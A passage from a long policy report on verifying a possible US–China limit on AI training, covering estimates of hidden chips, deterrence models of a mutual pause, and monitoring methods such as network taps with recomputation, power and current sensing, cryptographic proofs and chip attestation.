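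Electricity use has much the same problem. The figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* work out to about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100. A verifier with access to grid data could use this ratio to estimate the maximum number of chips in a building from its power use, but would not know whether they were training a model or forecasting the weather. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. An operator with its own gas turbines would not appear in the grid data.

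Intelligence agencies can combine these clues with intercepted messages and human sources. IFP wants American agencies to start tracking foreign computing now, as they track the material for nuclear bombs, partly because a government might need an agreement before better tools are ready. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else without exposing its source, which makes accusations hard to prove.

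Whistleblowers could reveal secret projects that sensors miss. If a project employs 1,000 people and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. With 100 people, it is 39 percent. The Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector exposed it, which suggests that these figures are far too high for a closed state. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A treaty could make reports more likely by protecting and paying people who report violations, although the government they accuse would have to let them leave.

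### How many missing chips would matter?

Suppose the two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. This is a hypothetical threshold, a hundred times the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds extra duties. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that speed, one H100 completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day, and the banned run takes about 29 million chip-days. The time it needs is therefore

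days = 29 million ÷ number of hidden chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western cloud computing. A colleague at ChinaTalk who estimated demand instead got 2.8 million, though the author warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true number were at the top of that range, inspectors who stopped looking after finding 660,000 would miss 940,000.

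| Hidden H100-equivalents | How the gap could arise | Time for the banned run |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One site at about the size where searches may start to work | 19 months |
| 79,000 | A 3 percent error in a stock of 2.7 million | 12 months |
| 270,000 | A 10 percent error | 3.5 months |
| 940,000 | Smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's range, not the median | 1 month |

To be confident that nobody could finish the run within a year, a verifier would have to account for all but about 79,000 of China's chips. Current public estimates are far less accurate than that. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the run times in the table would all be one-tenth as long, and the verifier would have to account for all but about 7,900 chips.

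A real secret project would probably take longer than these times, because it would also need chips for experiments before the main run. If the hidden chips were spread over many small sites, slow connections between them might halve their useful speed and so double the times. Training at lower precision could bring the times back down. Splitting up the chips would also make them harder to find. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 79,000 H100-equivalents in one place need about 55 megawatts. Spread over 16 sites, they need about 3.5 megawatts at each, which is hard to pick out among ordinary industrial buildings.

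China would have an even harder time counting American chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The January 2026 estimate puts the world total at 15 million H100-equivalents, so these companies would own at least 10 million, and 79,000 would be less than 1 percent of their holdings. China would have better records to work with, since the five companies publish accounts, but it would need them to be more accurate.

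### Smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips

Smuggling damages the count most because it breaks the link between a recorded sale and the chip's real location. Legal purchases gave Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, and its upper estimate would mean that most of China's AI computing power had been smuggled. Later evidence points towards the higher figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that is over 2 million H100-equivalents, well above the top of Epoch AI's range. Both estimates could be right, because Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025 and the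 other appeared a year later, but that would mean smuggling had continued on a huge scale.

The United States could promise amnesty to the owners of smuggled chips that China declares, which might give both governments a more accurate starting count. But this would reward people who broke US export rules, a serious political problem for Washington, and the owners might not believe the promise.

Chinese-made chips do not appear in American sales records. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, so IFP's range for Huawei spans about 245,000 H100-equivalents, three times what the verifier in the example could safely miss. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth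 memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, limits Huawei's production. For now, an American verifier could usefully check Huawei's claims by tracking memory. That check will weaken as Chinese memory makers expand, which Epoch AI expects by 2030, and inspectors would then need access to the Chinese chip plants.

Rented computing is a different problem because the chips may be fully declared but located in a third country. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered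 company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. The United States also suspects it of smuggling, so it may be a source of both rented and smuggled chips.

The best-known allegation about rented chips concerns Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him, but its headline is firmer than his claim. Kratsios did not say in that sentence that Moonshot had trained K3 in Thailand, and he called training only the likely purpose. Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Moonshot also reportedly looked at European data centres, mainly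 for capacity to run models, but it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

If Moonshot did train a model in Thailand, an inspector who had counted every chip in China would have missed it. A workable limit would therefore have to track who uses the chips as well as where they are. Cloud companies already record who rents which chips and for how long, for billing. Governments could require them to verify customers' identities and report anyone whose total approached the threshold. Ansari's main objection is that a customer can split a job among several providers, so the providers, or the governments that regulate them, would have to pool their records. Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore would need to take part, but they have a commercial interest in attracting data centres that do little to check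 their customers.

The United States may still find rented chips easier to monitor than smuggled ones, because the companies that own them keep logs, have a business to protect and often depend on American suppliers. Nobody keeps such logs for smuggled chips, and pushing Chinese companies out of foreign data centres might lead them to use more of these.

### How soon reliable checks could be ready

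The two most detailed studies of AI verification, both from 2025, conclude that governments could eventually check limits on large-scale computing but could not do so reliably at the time. Harack and colleagues, a large team led from Oxford, judged several types of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable if signed now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
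| Pooling resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They think separate monitoring devices, attached to networks or other equipment around the chips, might take only several months to design, build and install, while building new functions into the chips themselves would take several years. The devices would work with a neutral data centre that both governments would help build and secure. This centre would check each side's records without showing them to the other side. Satellites and spies would mainly deter a government from leaving sites off its declaration.

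Harack and colleagues deliberately made the technical problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies would be using the chips for secret work. Their political assumption is much more optimistic, because the timetable starts only once the major powers are making a serious effort.

Baker and colleagues, mostly from RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six layers of checks:

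- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle be enough to verify an agreement, so a country that cheated would have to defeat all six. The three that rely on people need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. A country could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, including how to build tamper-proof enclosures and how to spot a hidden flaw in a chip's design.

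Other estimates are longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, plus a year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. For meters inside the chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have them. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on technical verification, so even the shorter estimates depend on a much larger effort than anyone was making in 2026. If the two governments wanted a limit in 2027, they would have to rely on registries, inspectors and intelligence.

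### Why a pause gets harder to check as it goes on

Even an accurate count of chips would have to become more accurate as the stock grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate, 79,000 chips would fall from 3 percent of it to less than 1 percent in 14 months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how growth like this would affect a mutual pause. In the model, one country leads and another follows six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas spreading to it and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed.

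Now suppose both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips, with computing power doubling every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has four times the computing power it had at the start, so it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts cheating after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

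In the paper's example, each country scores 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught and 1.0 if the race resumes. A country therefore gains 0.7 (G) by cheating undetected and loses 1.5 (L) if it is caught. The formula used earlier for arms control, G / (G + L), puts the chance of detection needed to deter cheating at 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 percent. The required chance stays the same, but monitors have less and less time to reach it, so monitoring takes more work each month and costs more.

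| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches that level after 18.9 months, and the agreement then stops being worthwhile even though nobody has cheated. Halving the cost delays this point to month 31.8, and doubling it means the pause never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the point comes earlier, at month 10.9.

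These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says no evidence guides some of them. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. Yet in one run, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after restarting. A 32 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway would escape detection about two times in three. A country that believed losing the race would be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of detection, and would have to pay for much more monitoring to get it.

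Two countries that keep buying chips during a pause both get better at breaking out of it. This general result is more convincing than the dates. Gan finds that the date depends more on how fast computing power grows and on the cost of monitoring than on the other inputs tested. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. If it did not grow at all, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted.

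A long pause on training would therefore be much easier to sustain if it came with a limit on new chips. This would be expensive, because the same chips also serve ordinary customers, but new production is the easiest part of the stock to monitor. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent secret production for years by tracking the specialised machines that print advanced chips.

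The follower's strength also matters. If it had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China is far from having that much computing power, partly because of American export controls. The controls give the United States more time to respond to cheating, but they have also led to the smuggling that makes China's chips hard to count.

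## Checking what declared chips are doing

An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so an inspector cannot learn which is happening by counting the chips in a data centre. The inspector could find out by reading the operator's software, data and model weights, but a rival that could read the weights could also copy the model. The verifier (the party that checks) therefore has to find out whether the chips ran only what the prover (the party that operates them) declared, while learning almost nothing else.

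A declaration could make several kinds of claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples:

- these chips do only inference, not training
- the model running here is a particular one that passed certain tests
- training is following agreed code and data

Each claim needs different evidence. A verifier could test the first claim with fairly crude measurements, because chips behave differently during training and inference. Testing the second and third requires a way to confirm what a particular computation was.

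### From a customer's request to a report

In June 2026 Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published a design that could in principle test all three claims. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft that asks specialists to find its mistakes. It assumes that each government is trying to cheat or spy on the other but badly wants to avoid being caught. It also assumes that neither will wait years for new chips, so the equipment has to fit existing data centres.

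The prover's chips sit in groups of perhaps a few hundred. Each group connects to the outside world only through a monitored network cable, and guards, cameras and sensors watch for any other connection. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits at the boundary. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract:

1. The request arrives through the cable and the summary leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, without working out what any of it is.
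2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the data. Changing one letter of the summary would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the summary.
3. An optical splitter sends the hashes to the prover and the verifier at the same time. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
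4. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a log declaring what each stretch of it was.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching traffic, with the model and its settings, into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
6. Three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each confirm that the traffic matches the hash. Each then runs the model on the contract again to see whether the same summary comes out, and checks whether the model was on the approved list.
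7. If the three sets agree, a short report leaves the room on a cable that both sides can read. When nothing is wrong, the report need only list the hashes that passed.

The hashes fix the record before the prover knows which parts the verifier will choose. A prover that can't produce traffic matching a chosen hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different summary, or the three sets of computers disagree, the two sides investigate, since a technical fault could explain either result.

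In this design, each government relies on its own computers and compares results with the other, so they do not need a chip that both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The parts that both governments must trust here are simple optical ones, such as the splitters, in which strands of glass fibre touch. An inspector can examine these parts under a microscope.

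The verifier can even use a fast commercial AI chip that it does not fully trust. A small, simple processor gives the chip the contract but withholds the summary the prover claims to have produced, so the chip can't copy it and has to do the calculation.

The sealed room is the most sensitive part of the system for the prover, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's model weights there. Cankaya allows for practically no leakage from it. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

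Rerunning a computation shows only that it happened as declared. The rerun would match whether the model had planned a cyberattack or summarized a contract. Enforcing a ban on certain uses would also require the computers in the room to check what the model's text meant, probably by using another AI model as an inspector. One protocol that Cankaya describes lets such an inspector read private files but return only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Researchers do not yet know how reliably these inspectors would work on text written to mislead them.

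### How many samples are enough

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier relies on sampling. If a share *f* of the recorded work segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on an honest segment, and the verifier misses the cheating only if all *n* checks land on honest segments. With *f* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching the cheating, the same as in the earlier check for missing chips.

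| Segments checked | Detection if 1 percent are false | Detection if 0.1 percent are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

The total number of segments hardly affects how well sampling works, as long as there are far more segments than checks. Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion segments as on a million, which makes sampling attractive for data centres that handle billions of requests a day.

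Deterring a government may take fewer checks than the table suggests. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, a 32 percent chance of detection was enough. A verifier would reach that with about 40 checks if 1 percent of segments were false, and about 380 if 0.1 percent were. In the earlier example, about 3 percent of China's chips could finish a banned training run in a year. If those chips were declared, produced 3 percent of the segments and had false logs, 100 checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing them.

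These figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that the verifier chooses segments at random, so the prover cannot predict or influence the choice. Hashing the records before choosing the segments mostly ensures this.

The records must also be complete. The formula gives the chance of finding a false record, but it doesn't cover work that left no record. Completeness therefore depends on the guarded perimeter and on the tap covering every cable. Cankaya thinks engineers can keep any hidden communication below about a thousand bits a second but can't eliminate it. The verifier could also look for unexplained spare capacity. If a group of chips could have produced 100 million words in a day and its records account for 60 million, the prover would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the day.

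The last assumption is that every check gives the right answer. If each check recognised a false segment only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance, instead of 95 percent, of catching an operator that falsified 1 percent of its records. False alarms may be worse. If an honest operator's results fail to reproduce once in every thousand attempts, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one mismatch, the same chance that error-free checks would have of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 percent of its records.

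### Getting the same answer twice

Until recently, many engineers thought AI models could not reproduce their results exactly. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order may change depending on how many requests they are processing together. The differences are tiny, but a verifier who has to accept approximate matches cannot tell a rounding error from a small unreported change.

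Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how much of this variation is really random. The experiments ran standard, unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia chips, using models from several developers. Repeated runs gave identical results down to the last digit when the conditions stayed the same. An operator would need to record:

- the model of chip
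- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number for each pass through the model. Some results were truly random, which Cankaya traced to routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, was among the affected models, so at least one Chinese developer would face this problem unless it changed that routine.

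The second half of the experiment is more useful for two rivals with different hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. It predicted the results of individual blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For one type of block, the program exactly matched the results from four kinds of Nvidia chip (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values Cankaya compared. A Chinese verifier could therefore check work done on American chips without using an American chip.

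Imitating the chips is slow, but the verifier only has to do it for a sample of requests. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word, Cankaya calculates that three large server processors could do the raw arithmetic for 3,200 sampled requests a day. The overhead of imitating the chips probably raises that to 30 or more processors. If the samples were independent, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 percent of its work. But the calculation draws them as 50 batches of 64, and requests processed together are not really independent. Spreading the checks over more batches would work better, but it would take more computation.

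The results cover inference only. Training often uses addition whose order varies. Replacements exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. The program also handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every word, while most frontier models use only some of them. Cankaya expects the program to extend to those models and to other makers' chips. The experiments did not include Huawei's chips, which would matter most to an American verifier.

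Some of this work may happen without a treaty. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has published software whose results do not depend on batch size, and says this reduces speed only slightly. An earlier American version slowed inference by about 20 percent. Companies want reproducible results partly because reproducibility makes errors easier to find, so verifiers may benefit from engineering the companies would have done anyway.

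Recomputation can also work without exact matches. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a system that measures how well an honest rerun predicts each piece of output. The better the prediction, the less the output could hide from undeclared work. The verifier gets an upper limit on what could be hidden instead of a pass or fail. This is less satisfying, but may be easier to obtain for models whose outputs are hard to reproduce exactly.

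### Recording the traffic

Network taps are common in commercial use. Stock exchanges use them to keep timed records of trades, and one installation in Frankfurt used 60 devices. AI verification has stricter requirements because the United States and China would not trust each other's taps the way a commercial customer trusts its own.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for this purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It sits where a data centre's internal network meets the outside world and hashes the contents of each message as described above. It also rewrites the technical labels on the outside of each message and evens out the timing, so that neither can carry a hidden signal. Some of those labels have to be unpredictable for ordinary security reasons, so the prover and verifier generate them jointly, using a procedure like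 a coin toss that neither can control.

The team has published a design but has not yet built the device. They estimate that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months with fairly cheap parts. It would need to handle millions of messages a second on each cable, and a large site has many cables.

The prover would also have to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement lasted, so that it could answer a challenge about any part of it. This is manageable for text, though video would need much more storage. The team assumes about 200 bytes of packaging for every token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, roughly a tenth of them generated by models. Storing those generated tokens would take about 40 terabytes a day, which would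 fit on two or three large hard drives.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's upfront cost. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million. The estimate excludes the cost of guards, inspections and the sealed room.

A tap at the edge makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the perimeter, but it does not stop chips inside from doing that work. It is a strong check on training a secret model for use elsewhere, since the weights would have to leave through the monitored cable. It is weaker if the result is useful inside, for example when an AI company uses a model to do research in the same building. Monitoring each group of chips separately would help, but all the chips in a frontier training run constantly exchange data, so either the perimeter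 would have to surround all of them or the taps would have to copy the internal traffic too. Internal cables carry far more data, so Cankaya expects taps there to record only random samples and operators to install them in stages.

### Measuring power and current

A power meter needs much less access than a tap, because it never touches the prover's data. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and then start again. The cycle takes about a second, and the site's electricity use rises and falls with it. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

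Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a method to find this beat even when it speeds up or slows down, as it does when a chip overheats (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They adapted it from techniques for tracking submarines by sound and searching for gravitational waves. It works with a meter that takes two readings a second. On simulated data, when the operator was not trying to hide training runs, the method found at least 96 percent of them within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest cases.

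At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Judging a whole day at once works better. It caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised in the most effective way the team tried, with false alarms in only 0.1 percent of cases. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result. A government might decide to obey the rule rather than use that much extra compute to break it.

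The evidence is simulated, however, because the team had no recordings from a real data centre. The team's model of inference also depended partly on choices it made itself. The method detects a regular schedule, so other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger it, and power readings alone cannot prove that anyone is training a model.

#### One chip at close range

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor round the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current, at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip was sometimes idle, sometimes running inference on a small language model and sometimes training one. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, and had it raise an alarm when the current looked different.

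This is a sensible choice for a treaty because the verifier does not need to guess what a violation will look like. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. On the main test day it caught all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson had mixed into inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

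That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could watch a sample of the chips, require a longer pattern before raising an alarm, or treat an alarm as a reason to check the network records for that moment. The last option seems best, because the current shows only that the chip was doing something unusual, and recomputation can show what it was.

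The detector also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson tested it with one kind of flawed recording, it missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on permitted work, so a verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Testing it on known training would have revealed that flaw, but not every flaw. Verifiers would therefore need to control the recording session as carefully as the sensor. They would presumably need a new session whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work, which could be often.

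Kimpson describes two other experiments from 2026 in which software instead learned to tell training from inference by being shown examples of both. In one, the software used a current sensor and was right 97 percent of the time on kinds of model that were not among its examples. In the other, it reached 98 percent across nine types of chip using the chips' own readings, which a verifier could trust only if it trusted the chips. Accuracy fell sharply on some disguised training that was not among the examples.

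### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the sealed room. It lets a prover convince a verifier that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. For an AI model, it works roughly like this:

1. The prover publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which it cannot change afterwards.
2. It converts the computation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step was correct.
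3. The verifier sends random challenges about those equations. A prover whose computation was false would almost certainly fail at least one.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much longer. Proving a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes on one A100 chip. For training, they cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

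Proofs are slow because they use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on small numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. A single chip can handle it only because the program works through the model one layer at a time.

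Sampling makes these proofs practical for inference despite the computation they require. Cankaya calculates in the June paper that 100 chips, at about 15 minutes a proof, could produce roughly 11,000 proofs a day, using 0.05 percent of the hardware in a data centre of 200,000 chips. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests were false. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, so the same confidence would require 1,000 chips. That estimate extends a trend measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it could be well off.

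Proofs are also getting faster. The company Attestable proves output from a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. Output from the older system is proved at two to three tokens a second, although the hardware and the type of proof differ.

Two problems would remain even if proofs took little computing power. Current systems prove what a whole-number version of the model computed, and its results differ slightly from what the customer received. More importantly, a proof shows that a declared computation took place but not that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier would still need a guarded perimeter and a complete record of the traffic.

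### Security features inside the chips

Some chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software running in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of the processor that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. According to *Independent Attestation Verification*, a guide from Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells checking tools, an attestation comes with hashes that identify the software, a random number that shows the report is new, and certificates that trace the signature back to the chip's maker.

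Ansari considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant example because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, not just on the processor next to it. An American regulator could probably use this to confirm which software an American company was running without seeing the model or its data. Ansari still thinks governments should not rely on the technology without more research, and cites an assessment that the technology cannot yet verify a workload in detail unless someone looks at the customer's code or data.

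Rivals would struggle to trust the signature on a chip's attestation. Beijing would have to believe that Nvidia had built the chip honestly and had kept its signing keys from the American government. Washington would have to believe the same about Huawei and the Chinese government. The maker's certificate can't settle this, because the other side distrusts the maker too. Attestations could still add to other evidence, particularly if an independent check had recently confirmed some of them.

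### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Access the verifier needs | What it could reveal | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 | Fit with existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps with recomputation | Monitored cables, a guarded building and a sealed computer room | Little outside the room, though weights pass through it | Low for taps at the edge; guards and the room are extra | Inference checks work in experiments; a pilot of the system is under way | Good |
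| Site power meter | One meter on the incoming supply | How busy the site is | Very low | Tested on simulated data | Good |
| Current sensors | A clamp on each monitored chip, plus a supervised recording of permitted work | The type of work | Low for each chip, considerable for a whole site | Tested on a few chips | Fair |
| Cryptographic proofs | No access to private data | Usually the model's general structure | High for each check, modest with sampling | Works for small and medium models | Good for computing, but still needs a perimeter |
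| Security features in chips | The chip's signed reports | Which software is running | Low if the chip already has them | On sale, but not reliable enough between rivals | Newer chips only |

Taps with recomputation are the only approach in the table that could fairly soon let a distrustful rival check what a computation was and whether anything else left the building. They are also the most intrusive. A plausible arrangement would use meters everywhere as an inexpensive alarm, and taps with recomputation at the largest sites. As proofs come to require less computation, they could gradually replace the sealed room, the part of the system that companies are likely to fear most.

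Checks on inference will probably be ready well before checks on training. They would still help verify a cap on training, because most of a country's data centres could declare that they do inference only. The verifier would then need to confirm that their output matched the declared models. It could send inspectors to the few sites that declared training, at least until recomputation worked for training too.

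### Pilots and people

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot's checking method tolerates small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

The other main pilot focuses on trying to defeat the checks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site that will start with two servers, each holding eight H100s, and three claims to check, including where the computing takes place. The institute that hosts the servers runs the red team, which makes these attempts. Lucid does not see the red team's plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing that the results will be public even if they are bad. Amodo says a government is paying for the red team. This is a much better test than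 a developer's own demonstration, because a government learns little from a check that has passed only friendly testing.

Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses. An earlier Lucid Computing facility was even smaller, and the company warned researchers that its single cabinet was unsuitable for measuring what large clusters do. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work together on a large cluster in normal use.

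IFP considers none of the technologies mature, and equipment is one obstacle to developing them. It estimates that a rack of the latest AI hardware costs more than $3 million and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions. The shortage of specialists may be a bigger obstacle, since IFP counts barely 50 worldwide and calls even that number optimistic.

IFP wants the American government and AI companies to set up a consortium to pay for shared hardware, prizes and a complete verifiable data centre. It proposes a contest in which each team runs real AI work on its own small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would produce a record of how often checks fail against capable people trying to beat them, which verification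 research badly lacks.

Forecasts of when the technology could be ready vary with assumptions about government spending. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, puts the monitoring technology one to two years away. Its author has recommended grants to groups building it, so he knows the work but may be inclined to optimism. That timetable looks plausible for taps and inference checks, which need engineering more than new science, but optimistic for training, where nobody has yet published a demonstration of exact recomputation at frontier scale.

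## Limits that checks on computing would miss

Network taps and power meters may one day show that a data centre ran no training job above an agreed size. They would not show whether a company had published a dangerous model or skipped a safety test, or whether a person had approved a missile strike. Nor would they detect that a researcher had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing. Whether anyone can check limits on these things depends on what a country would have to do to break them and what evidence that would leave.

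### Publishing a dangerous model

A company breaks a ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models by putting the weights online, where anyone can download them, including foreign officials. Those officials would almost certainly notice a violation without inspectors. With the gains and penalties in the earlier deterrence example, a side that cheated would expect to lose more than it gained as long as the other side punished more than one release in three, even if the cheating side kept the whole gain.

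The threat of a penalty has to deter companies before they publish a model, however, because nobody can recall it afterward. A company could publish anonymously or claim that thieves had leaked the weights. An agreement could hold each government responsible for leaks from its own companies, but in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. A government might then face a penalty for a theft it had tried to prevent. Private transfers, such as a company giving its weights to an ally's army, are harder to detect because nothing is published.

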